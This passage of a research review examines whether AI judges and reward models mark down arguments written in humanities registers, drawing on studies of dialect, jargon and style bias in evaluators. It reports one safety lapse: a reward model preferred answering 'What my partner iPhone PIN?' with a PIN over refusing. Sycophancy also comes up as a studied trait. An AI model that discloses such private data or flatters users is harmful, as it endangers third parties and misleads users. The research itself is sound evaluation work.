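# Do AI judges and reward models discount arguments written in humanities registers?

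## What AI judges score, and what counts as discounting a register

Language models now grade a good deal of what people and other language models write. Two kinds of automatic evaluator do most of this grading. Developers train a reward model on human or AI preferences to give any text a numerical score, then use the scores to train chatbots. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) prompted to score a text or to choose between two. Judges began as a cheap way to compare chatbots, but *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists proposals to use them to referee scientific papers, grade student work and assess job applications. Both kinds of evaluator learn what good writing is from particular texts and raters. They might therefore mark an argument down for its style, for example because it reads like philosophy or like critical theory, the tradition of social criticism concerned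 with whose interests institutions and ideas serve.

Take the claim that rivalry between AI companies shortens safety testing, that more dangerous faults then reach the public, and that every additional rival makes this worse. Here are three invented versions. A technical report might have:

> Competitive release schedules shorten pre-deployment testing, which lowers the probability of detecting hazardous faults before release. The number of undetected faults in public use should rise with the number of competing developers.

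In the manner of critical theory:

> Competition disciplines the laboratories. Under that discipline testing appears only as lost time, and the dangers that this lost time would have disclosed pass unexamined into public life. Each new rival tightens the discipline.

And as a plain essay:

> When companies race each other, testing is the easiest thing to cut because nobody sees a skipped week of checks. Dangerous faults that someone would have caught then reach the public, and we should expect more of these faults as more companies join the race.

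Suppose a judge gives the technical version 8 out of 10, the essay 7 and the critical-theory version 6. Whether these scores are unfair depends on the judge's instructions. If the judge is asked which passage would suit an engineering manual, the ranking is reasonable. If it is asked how sound the argument is, the ranking needs explaining, since all three passages make the same claims and none offers evidence. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its definitions, under which a change of register should not affect the verdict when the criterion is whether a claim overreaches its evidence, but may affect it when the criterion is tone. One could also dispute that the three passages make the same claims, because a reader trained in critical theory may take "disciplines" to imply a view of how power works on people that "reduce" does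 not.

### How a reward model learns its scores

Training starts from comparisons. A chatbot produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model marks one of them as better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), named after the practice of training chatbots on such preferences, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the whole text into a single number, r. They then adjust the model until the differences between its scores fit the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests:

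P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is σ(1), about 0.73. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the rater preferred A and about 1.31 if the rater preferred B. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together and eventually puts B's above A's.

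This procedure doesn't record why A won, so any feature more common in winning answers than in losing ones can raise r, whether or not it made the answers better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that technical vocabulary can become a proxy for quality in this way.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, but adding a constant to one register alone changes how that register compares with others. If a reward model subtracts 0.7 from every answer in a humanities register, two humanities answers still compare exactly as before, and a test confined to humanities texts would not reveal the penalty. Against an equally good technical answer, though, the humanities answer's predicted chance of winning falls from 0.5 to σ(−0.7), about 0.33. A chatbot trained against this reward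 model will get a higher reward for the technical wording whenever it tries both, and will drift towards it.

### How a prompt turns a language model into a judge

An LLM can act as a judge with only a prompt and no additional training. The textbook reprints a widely copied prompt from MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chatbots. The prompt tells the model to judge two answers impartially and to consider their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a code for the first answer, the second or a tie. The prompt also tells the model to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, but not the answers' register.

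*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI judges by whether they evaluate one text, a pair or a list, whether they are given a reference answer, and whether they return a score, a ranking, a label or written feedback. A judge that scores texts one at a time can disadvantage a register without comparing it with another.

Scores therefore depend heavily on how a judge interprets words like "depth". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that readers legitimately disagree about what makes an idea "novel" or an application "strong", and that a judge applying such a term has to settle on one reading. Written definitions are only a limited help. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges often use their own interpretation of a criterion, and that they conflate separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. A judge that conflates criteria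 may be scoring polish when the instructions ask for soundness.

### Register, dialect, jargon, framing and paradigm

A register is a way of writing tied to a situation or a field, such as the technical report, critical theory or the personal essay. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) follows the linguists Biber and Conrad in treating a register's features as functional, meaning that they occur because they suit the occasion and the purpose. For example, the short causal sentences in the technical version above make it easy to see what one would measure, while the abstractions in the critical-theory version let one sentence cover a whole industry. Registers overlap, and the same author can write in several.

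Unlike a register, a dialect belongs to a group of speakers. It has its own grammar and sounds, and people mostly learn it from the community they grow up in. Evidence that reward models favour Standard American English over African American English (AAE) is therefore about dialect, and it applies to writing in critical theory only by analogy.

Jargon, or specialised vocabulary, is one ingredient of a register and the easiest to vary by itself. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a sentence about exercise keeping blood pressure and weight healthy becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The humanities have their own jargon, and a judge's preference for medical terms is weak evidence of how it will treat a word like "reification".

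Framing is what an argument treats as the problem and its cause. One could change the framing of the opening claim by blaming governments that let companies grade their own tests, while keeping the register of a technical report. A paradigm is broader than a framing. It is a school of research with its own view of what counts as evidence and good method. Researchers in one paradigm would want a measured rate of missed faults before accepting the claim, while those in another might accept a close reading of a company's internal documents as evidence.

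Published work on AI in critical theory usually combines that field's vocabulary, diagnosis, standards of evidence and prose style, so comparing published humanities papers with engineering papers cannot show which of these features a judge reacted to. Separating them requires matched pairs of texts that are meant to say the same thing and differ only in the feature being tested.

### Three things a low score can mean

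The simplest possibility is a level gap, an average difference in score between two registers when content and quality are equal. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) draws on statistical models from educational testing that separate a rater's severity from the writer's ability and the difficulty of the task. In these terms, a level gap is severity that depends on the register.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, measured such a gap. They wrote good answers to 20 essay questions, rewrote each in casual language with slang, and had two open models from 2024 mark all of them out of 10. The casual versions lost an average of 1.90 points with LLaMA 3.3 70B and 1.20 with Qwen 2.5 72B, despite an instruction in the prompt not to penalise informal language. Similar rewrites of programming answers lost almost no points. The original essays were all good,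 so the experiment cannot show whether casual language also made the models worse at telling good essays from bad.

That ability is discrimination, meaning how far an evaluator separates sound arguments from flawed ones within one register. It can fail even when the average scores look fine, as this invented set of scores shows. The two sound arguments are equally sound, and the two flawed ones share the same flaw.

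| Register (invented scores) | Sound argument | Flawed argument | Average | Sound minus flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 7.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| Humanities | 7.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 0.6 |

The good humanities argument scores 0.7 lower than its technical counterpart, and the bad one scores 1.3 higher. Because the humanities register averages 6.8 against 6.5, an audit based only on averages would show a slight bias in its favour. A funder with a cut-off of 7.5 would accept the good argument only in its technical version. With a cut-off of 6, the funder would accept the bad argument only in its humanities version.

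A gap of 0.6 is also small compared with the noise in a judge's scores. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review the same ten papers ten times each. The scores of the four most consistent models varied with a standard deviation of about half a point. If noise of that size follows a bell curve, the flawed humanities argument would outscore the sound one in roughly one comparison out of five. For the technical pair, this would almost never happen.

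The remaining possibility is that the lower score is right. The humanities text may argue less well, or a rewrite may have lost a qualification that the original depended on. A formula from *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) keeps the cases apart. In its usual form it is:

P(score of k or higher) = σ(α(θ − β_k))

Here θ is the true quality of the text, β_k is the quality at which the judge starts to award a k, and α is how steeply marks rise with quality. The paper fits α and β to variants of a prompt, such as a paraphrase or one with typos, but one could fit them to registers instead. A level gap would then appear as a higher β for humanities texts, a loss of discrimination as a lower α, and a real difference in quality as a lower θ. A single low score could come from any of the three, so any experiment on the question needs sound and flawed arguments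 in every register to tell them apart.

Chen and colleagues come close to this separation for single claims. Some of their edits changed only the wording, including the register, while others made a claim broader or more certain than its evidence allowed. Three human annotators checked which edits changed the claim. The researchers then set a cut-off for each of seven judges so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the wording-only edits. At those cut-offs, verdicts stayed the same on an average of 94.5% of the wording-only edits and changed on only 5.3% of the register edits. But they changed on just 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. Judges like these could appear to treat two registers equally and still miss most of the flaws in both. The experiment did not compare how well the judges caught overclaiming in different registers, so it leaves open whether they miss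 more of it in critical theory.

### The nearest study to a direct test

Searches of the preprint literature up to early December 2026 found no study that scores the same argument about AI risk in humanities and technical registers. The closest study, by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, covers only technical writing. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once in a confident style and once in a hedged one, under instructions to preserve the scientific content. Six models then reviewed the versions separately.

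All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one. The ratio ranged from 1.3 to 1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7 to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Sonnet, 21.0% of papers passed the acceptance threshold only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged one. Wording that imitated native or non-native academic English made little difference by comparison. Most of the effect looks like a penalty for hedging, because all six models scored the hedged rewrites below the original papers, while only two scored the confident rewrites above them.

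Macharla Vasu and colleagues treat hedging as style, but Chen and colleagues count removing a hedge as an edit that changes a claim, because "may improve" commits the writer to less than "improves". If Chen and colleagues are right, some of the lower marks reflected a real difference in the papers' claims, and the result is not a pure level gap. The automatic check of factual consistency weakly supports this view. The hedged versions scored 0.895 against the originals, the lowest of the four kinds of rewrite, and 0.935 once the researchers removed the hedges. Rewriting an AI-risk argument as an essay or as critical theory would change far more than its hedges, so the same objection would apply more strongly.

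### Human agreement as a disputed yardstick

The obvious way to check a judge's marks is to compare them with people's. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like if its agreement with human raters is within one standard deviation of the average agreement among those raters. Such comparisons reveal some biases. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people preferred text with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose 57% of the time, while four of five models did so 73% to 97% of the time.

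Part of the dispute is statistical. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time on MT-Bench scores only about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement. Consistency doesn't help much either, since two of the judges repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly and still favoured answers in a particular position.

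A deeper objection, from Chehbouni and colleagues, is that researchers collect human ratings with vague instructions and shifting definitions, so a judge can match the ratings without anyone knowing what qualities they measure. Chen and colleagues found that a simple program using only surface features such as length and punctuation reproduces 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Either people voted partly on these features or good answers happen to share them, and the data cannot distinguish these explanations.

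Human raters also disagree with each other, and averaging their scores hides this. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined ratings of commit messages, the notes programmers attach to changes in code. All six raters gave the same mark in only 8.5% of cases when judging how well a message described the change. On code summaries that divided the raters, GPT-4-turbo seemed to match the panel better than people did, but so did a human rater put in its place. This apparent advantage came from how the researchers chose the summaries. They had selected cases on which the remaining raters disagreed, which made those raters look poor.

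A judge can agree closely with people and still react strongly to wording. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured confident versions by the widest margin, but its scores on the original papers also matched human reviewers' scores best. Its agreement with the reviewers was 0.882, higher than the 0.835 they reached among themselves. Human reviewers may also favour confident wording, in which case a model that matched them would do the same. The choice of people matters even more for arguments about AI risk, because most of a panel of engineers could prefer one text while most of a panel of philosophers preferred the other. A judge that agreed closely with the engineers would then look accurate to them and biased to the philosophers.

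## Reward models and African American English

Researchers have run several large tests of reward models on African American English (AAE), and none on critical theory or philosophy. AAE's features include the option to leave out "is" and "are" in the present tense and the use of an unchanging "be" for habitual actions or states. Lin, Mao and colleagues put the number of speakers at around 33 million in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024). Most of the tests use matched pairs of texts in AAE and Standard American English (SAE). The test results conflict, and much of the conflict comes from how the researchers obtained their AAE texts.

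### Seventeen reward models and rule-made AAE

In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested 17 reward models of roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters. They started from RewardBench, a public test set in which every item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Human annotators picked the better answer for some items. For others, the makers of the test paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's and counted the strong model's as better. Mire and colleagues dropped items containing computer code, since a dialect rule could break a program, which left 1,843 of the 2,985 items.

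Software then turned the prompts and answers into AAE. Ten rules changed the grammar and ten more changed the spelling to reflect pronunciation. In earlier checks, panels of three AAE speakers accepted the output of each grammar rule at least 91.4% of the time. In those checks, AAE-speaking linguistics students gave the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

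Mire and colleagues first measured accuracy, meaning how often a model scores the better answer above the worse one. All 17 models were less accurate in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some of the errors concerned safety. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in SAE, one model scored a refusal higher, but when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer "1234" higher. For a question about blood tests, another model scored a cautious reply higher in SAE and an eager offer to read the results higher in AAE, although the rules had left the question unchanged. A dialect classifier found very little AAE in the public datasets used to train these models, which may partly explain their lower accuracy in AAE.

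On the rule-made texts, every model also gave the SAE versions higher scores on average. Mire and colleagues expressed this level gap as Cohen's d, which divides the average difference between two sets of scores by a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The models' values ranged from 0.44 to 1.03. If the divisor is the spread of the differences within pairs, as is usual for paired data, and those differences follow a bell curve, the SAE version would score higher in about 67% of pairs with the least biased model and 85% with the most biased.

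A chatbot in training receives rewards for different answers to the same prompt, so the comparison closest to real use holds the prompt fixed and changes only the answer. All 17 models scored SAE answers higher than AAE answers, both when the prompt was in AAE (d between 0.34 and 0.85) and when it was in SAE (d between 0.39 and 0.96). In most models, the preference was slightly weaker for AAE prompts. Training a chatbot on these scores would push it to answer AAE prompts in SAE.

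Ordinary language models show a similar but less uniform tendency. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six and found that all of them rated SAE continuations as more predictable than AAE ones, even after a passage in AAE. But when the models had to choose a continuation for AAE text, Phi-4 chose SAE 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time.

Answering AAE in SAE isn't clearly a fault. In the experiments of *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that wrote AAE did no better than SAE ones, even among AAE speakers, although users preferred an African American voice in spoken conversation. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), which draws on the same research, reports that AAE speakers rated text chatbots lower as the density of AAE features rose. A reward model that prefers SAE replies may therefore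 reflect what many AAE speakers want from a chatbot. That preference doesn't justify the drop in accuracy, because there the models more often chose the worse of two answers in the same dialect.

### A different result with human-written AAE

Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Of these, 2,019 were AAE tweets with human translations into SAE, and 346 came from other online sources and transcribed speech. On these texts the general preference for SAE disappeared. Six models significantly favoured SAE, nine significantly favoured AAE, and two showed no significant difference. The effects ranged from 0.34 in favour of SAE to 0.65 in favour of AAE.

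Five of the models show how little one result predicts the other. Positive numbers mean a preference for SAE.

| Reward model | d on rule-made AAE | d on human-written AAE |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 0.87 | −0.26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 0.47 | −0.65 |

Across all 17 models, bias on rule-made AAE and bias on real AAE correlate at only about 0.2. A reward model chosen for its small bias on rule-made AAE could easily be one of the more biased models on real AAE.

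A further analysis by Mire and colleagues still gives the original finding some support. They used the dialect classifier to score how strongly each human-written text resembled AAE, and nine of the 17 models tended to give lower rewards to texts that scored higher. This is weaker evidence than the matched pairs because the tweets cover different topics, and some topics may be both more common in AAE tweets and rewarded less.

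One explanation for the conflict is that the rules produced strange writing. They raised the classifier's AAE score for the better answers only from 0.06 to 0.10, whereas AAE written by people scored 0.39. The resulting texts were still mostly SAE, with dropped verbs and respelled words scattered through them. A reward model might give such texts lower scores because they are awkward, without penalizing AAE as people write it.

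The missing prompts are another possible cause. Tweets don't answer a question, so Mire and colleagues left the prompt empty, a situation that reward models rarely meet in training. Some models may cope with this worse than others. The three largest preferences for AAE all came from models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts a chatbot on people's choices without building a separate reward model. The reward of such a model is a comparison of two probabilities:

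r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the model after preference training, and π_ref is the model before it. The reward is positive if training made the answer more likely. It is unclear what the reward means when the prompt is empty and the answer is a tweet.

The direction of rewriting also differed. In the rule-made set, rules turned SAE originals into AAE, but in the human-written set people had mostly translated AAE originals into SAE. An evaluator that scored originals higher than rewrites, regardless of dialect, would favour SAE in the first set and AAE in the second, which is roughly what happened. Mire and colleagues didn't test this possibility. They think the unusual content and format of the human-written data probably explain part of the conflict, and suggest that future studies use prompts and answers that AAE speakers have written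 in both dialects.

### Misunderstanding AAE and disliking it

In tests by Lin and colleagues, however, rule-made AAE was easier for models than AAE written by speakers. They hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other AAE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that they kept the essential facts. The benchmark, ReDial, needs no judge because every problem has a known answer or a set of tests that a program must pass.

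On average, models solved 59.7% of the problems in SAE and 52.9% in AAE, a relative drop of more than 10%. The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, but telling it to reason step by step narrowed the gap from 11.6 points to 4.3. Models also did better when told to restate the problem in standard English before answering, but they still scored lower than they did on the SAE originals without this help.

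Lin and colleagues then used rules to insert AAE grammar into the SAE problems. Accuracy generally fell as they added more features, but even the largest number of features lowered it less than the human rewrites did. This is partly because AAE speakers changed whole phrases, such as writing "wrap it up" where the original said to encode the answer, and no grammar rule would produce these changes. Sometimes the model misinterpreted the purpose of a sentence. For example, GPT-4o interpreted an instruction on what to name a Python function as a general remark that it was going to write one.

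Unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the lower accuracy on AAE problems either. Lin and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. For Llama-3.1-70B, it averaged 9.4 on the SAE problems and 17.5 on the AAE ones. They added typing errors to the SAE problems until these were as hard to predict as the AAE versions, and the larger models still solved more of the misspelled problems than the AAE ones.

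Rule-made AAE drew a larger penalty than text by AAE speakers when reward models scored it, but a smaller one when language models had to solve problems. Both results could hold if scores depend on how natural the text reads and problem-solving depends on how easily a model can decode it. Rule-made text is awkward but easy to decode because it keeps the original's phrasing, while text by AAE speakers is natural but contains expressions that a model may misread. A study that used only rule-made texts could then overestimate how much evaluators penalize a dialect and underestimate how often they misread it. This explanation is a conjecture, since the experiments used different models and materials, but it applies equally to studies of register. A program that replaced technical terms with words from critical theory would produce pastiche, and a judge's low score for pastiche wouldn't show how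 the judge scores writing by real critical theorists.

### When only the question changes dialect

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Yang used a corrected version of ReDial with 1,200 problems and attached the known correct answer to each. The answer was identical in both conditions, and only the question changed dialect. For each problem i, Yang calculated:

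Δr_i = r(SAE question, answer) − r(AAE question, answer)

If a reward model responded only to meaning, these differences would average zero. The average was not zero for eight of the ten models. On average, five scored the answer higher after the SAE question and three after the AAE question.

Which dialect earned higher rewards also depended on the subject. Pooled across the ten models, rewards were 0.43 higher with SAE questions in programming, but 0.08 higher with AAE questions in logic and 0.14 higher with AAE questions in planning. The small difference in mathematics was not significant. Each of the ten models favoured SAE on some tasks and AAE on others. Two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) came from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. The one built on the base version favoured SAE by 0.41, while the one built on the version already trained to follow instructions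 favoured AAE by 0.19.

These effects are small, with a pooled d of no more than 0.25 for any task. Some individual models showed larger effects. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reported test statistic of 14.42 over 1,200 pairs gives a d of about 0.42 in favour of SAE, which is still near the bottom of the range Mire and colleagues found for rule-made text.

Even the larger gaps may have little effect on chatbots trained with these reward models. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a model could score every answer to an AAE question 0.4 lower and still rank the answers the same way. Training does not penalize such an offset, which may help explain why Yang's gaps change direction so readily. The offset would do harm if a developer compared scores across prompts, for instance by discarding every conversation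 below a cut-off. The loss of accuracy in *Rejected Dialects* is a more serious problem for training, because the models ranked answers to the same prompt wrongly.

### What "contextual, not lexical" means

Reward models may simply penalize certain words, such as "wanna", wherever they appear. To test this, Yang collected tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) found only in the AAE texts, including "wanna" and "lil", and others found only in the SAE texts, including "Calculate" and "regardless". Yang then used each token as the whole answer to a fixed question asking for the greatest thing ever.

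Nine of the ten models gave the AAE-only tokens higher scores on average, and the mean d across the models was 0.24 in favour of those tokens. Yang concludes that the rewards are "contextual, not lexical", meaning that a model's response to the dialect depends on the surrounding text and can't be worked out by adding up its scores for single words. A reward model that scores "wanna" above "Calculate" in isolation may still score an answer lower when the question is in AAE.

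The conclusion is probably right, but the experiment supports it less directly than it seems to. The isolated tokens were answers, while in the full problems the dialect appeared only in the questions. The two lists of tokens also differ in meaning, and a casual word may fit a question about the greatest thing ever better than "Calculate" does. At the least, the result is evidence against the idea that reward models simply penalize a fixed list of AAE words. For a study of register, this suggests that the score a judge gives the word "reification" on its own would be a poor guide to how it scores an argument that needs the word.

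Yang also tested nine base models, the language models from which developers build chatbots and reward models. All nine had more trouble predicting the AAE problems than the SAE ones. The average gap in loss was about 0.56 nats per token, which means the models gave the actual next token about 43% less probability in AAE, taking a geometric average. Yang then compared how training on each text would adjust a model. The adjustments for the AAE and SAE versions of the same problem had a similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated SAE problems. Deleting 15% of the characters from an SAE problem changed the adjustments about as much as rewriting it in AAE.

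Yang's results don't support a simple link between how well a base model predicts AAE and whether the reward model built on it marks AAE down. All nine base models predicted AAE less well, yet three of the ten reward models gave higher scores when the question was in AAE.

Yang also found the reasoning gap in eight models newer than those Lin and colleagues tested. With step-by-step reasoning, all eight did worse on the problems in AAE than in SAE, by between 1.5 and 5.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% in SAE and 88.0% in AAE.

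### Covert judgements about the speaker

In 1960, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues published the matched-guise test, in which listeners hear the same passage in two accents or languages and describe the speakers. Since the content is the same, differences in the descriptions point to attitudes about the groups that speak that way. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the test to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They put a text in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", into a prompt about the kind of person who says it, and did the same with the Standardized American English version. The prompts never mentioned race.

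For each adjective, they compared the probabilities that the model gave it as a continuation. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, write the score for matched texts as:

q(t) = average over pairs of log [P(t | AAE text) / P(t | SAE text)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after an AAE text and 1% after the SAE version, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model associates the trait more with AAE.

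Hofmann and colleagues applied this method to 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five in surveys of American stereotypes from 1933 and 1951. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for SAE.

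Training on human feedback changed what the models said openly about African Americans but had little effect on their covert associations. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had. They scored the adjectives each model linked most strongly to African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When dialect was the only cue, the change from −1.15 to −1.03 was not statistically significant. These models are old, but Barnhart and colleagues found something similar with Llama 3. They trained it on human preferences in three ways, one of which used the OffsetBias reward model that Mire and colleagues also tested. None of the three changed Llama 3's covert associations much. Training on preference examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into AAE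 shifted them only slightly.

Llama 3 associated both the most favourable and the least favourable traits with AAE, and neutral ones with SAE, so its bias was not uniformly negative. The method also measures what a model infers about a speaker, and a judge could infer unfavourable traits but still score the speaker's argument fairly, or infer favourable traits and score it unfairly.

### Scoring alone and side by side

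Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested a task closer to what an LLM judge does. They asked three models to rate the content of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, some of which (articulation, incoherence, sophistication) apply to writing as much as to people. The models saw each tweet either alone or next to its version in the other dialect.

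All three models rated the SAE tweets as more articulate when scoring each tweet alone, with d between about 0.59 and 0.69. Most of the gaps grew when the models compared tweets side by side, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by an average of 52%. However, other versions of Llama showed no consistent growth when the prompt didn't name the dialects. Anyone testing a judge still has reason to try both formats, because a judge that ranks candidates against each other may penalize a way of writing more than its separate scores suggest.

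Rounded scores can also hide a difference. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes gave both versions of a tweet similar marks for intelligence, but assigned more probability to the low end of the scale for the AAE version.

Kondapally and colleagues also labelled the tweets as SAE or AAE in some prompts, which widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini in the side-by-side format. They present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models described African Americans favourably when a prompt mentioned them. The two findings may be compatible, because naming a racial group is different from naming a dialect. A model trained to avoid racial insults may not have been trained to avoid disparaging nonstandard English.

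The bias was hard to correct. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the SAE version alone. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits but widened it for others, including intelligence and articulation. Asking for fair ratings in the prompt sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording and between runs.

Agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their material. The same collection of 2,019 AAE tweets and translations supplied the matched texts for Hofmann and colleagues, Barnhart and colleagues, and Kondapally and colleagues, as well as most of the human-written pairs in *Rejected Dialects*. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) uses 260 pairs from it to study decisions about housing. If the crowd workers who translated the tweets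 also tidied them up, that would affect every one of these studies. Tweets also contain very little reasoning for a judge to assess, so the collection can't show whether dialect distorts the marking of an extended argument.

### From dialect to register

AAE is a stigmatised dialect that identifies its speakers as members of a group, while academic humanities prose identifies its writers mostly as educated people. This difference matters because Hofmann and colleagues found a prejudice against AAE that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against departures from SAE could explain. They tested this by running the same experiments on other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and on texts with random noise. Their results therefore don't show that models will penalise any writing that departs from a technical norm.

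The associations might even favour the humanities. "Professor" was among the occupations that the models linked least to AAE, and the models presumably associate critical theory with professors. If evaluators reward signs of education, they could score a weak argument in that register too high. Jadhav and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the penalty on casual essays: models learn from academic papers, books and news to associate formal writing with high quality, and from social media to associate informal writing with low quality. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a judge is more likely to penalise a conversational essay about AI risk than a dense article in a philosophy journal.

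Even if critical theory is prestigious at universities, the people who rate answers for AI companies may find it pretentious or tiring. Reward models trained on their choices would then learn to score it lower, and none of the work on AAE could detect this.

The loss of accuracy is easier to extend to humanities registers, because it doesn't depend on stigma. If reward models are less accurate on AAE partly because their training data contain little of it, they may also be less accurate on any register that is rare in those data. Critical theory is plausibly rare there, since answers to everyday questions seldom take that form, though nobody appears to have counted. A model that misses the instruction in an AAE sentence, as in ReDial, might also misread critical theory. It might take "discipline" to mean punishment, when the writer means the way institutions train people to govern themselves,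 and then score an argument that the writer didn't make.

The comparison is harder to make for humanities registers, however. An AAE speaker can restate a mathematics problem without changing the numbers or the correct answer, but a critical theorist who restates a technical argument may change what counts as a cause or as evidence. There is usually no answer key to check the new version against.

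The stakes also differ. Mire and colleagues cite research on AAE speakers who feel frustrated and excluded when they have to switch to standard English to get good service from a system. A scholar who rewrites an article for a technical judge also does extra work and may lose a distinction that the argument needed, but the judge isn't penalising the language of the scholar's family and neighbours. The AAE results are a good reason to test whether evaluators can tell sound critical theory from flawed critical theory, but a poor basis for predicting that critical theory will score low on average.

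## Jargon, lists and plain prose

Researchers can change a text's vocabulary and layout without changing the writer's dialect, so these experiments come closer to testing the effect of register. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose jargon-filled answers more than twice as often as people did. This is evidence against a general mistrust of specialised words, which would hurt critical theory and philosophy along with every other technical field. The results on layout are worse for the humanities, because most evaluators tested favour headings and lists over prose, and humanities arguments usually come in unbroken paragraphs.

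### Making pairs that differ in one feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting (which they call structure), jargon, vagueness, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For length, structure and jargon, they used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. Because testing sycophancy requires a user who has an opinion, they generated 100 leading questions, such as whether modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language technology.

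GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it to add one feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The two rewrites formed a matched pair. For jargon, the first rewriting prompt asked for terminology suited to "a technically proficient audience", and the second asked for simple language that a non-expert could follow. The experiment therefore compares jargon with deliberately simple language, not with the ordinary style of an educated writer.

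Seven evaluators judged the pairs. Four were reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork v0.2, a public collection of preferences. The other three were the LLM judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These three were asked which answer was better, could declare a tie, and were given no criteria.

For each feature, three people also judged each of the 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Most of these raters were online workers in the United States and Britain who had passed a test for AI rating tasks. The vagueness questions required specialist knowledge, so the researchers rated those pairs themselves.

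The two measures are simple. Let m_i be 1 if the evaluator prefers the version with the added feature in pair i, and 0 otherwise. Let h_i be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs:

skew = (1/N) Σ m_i

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |m_i − h_i|

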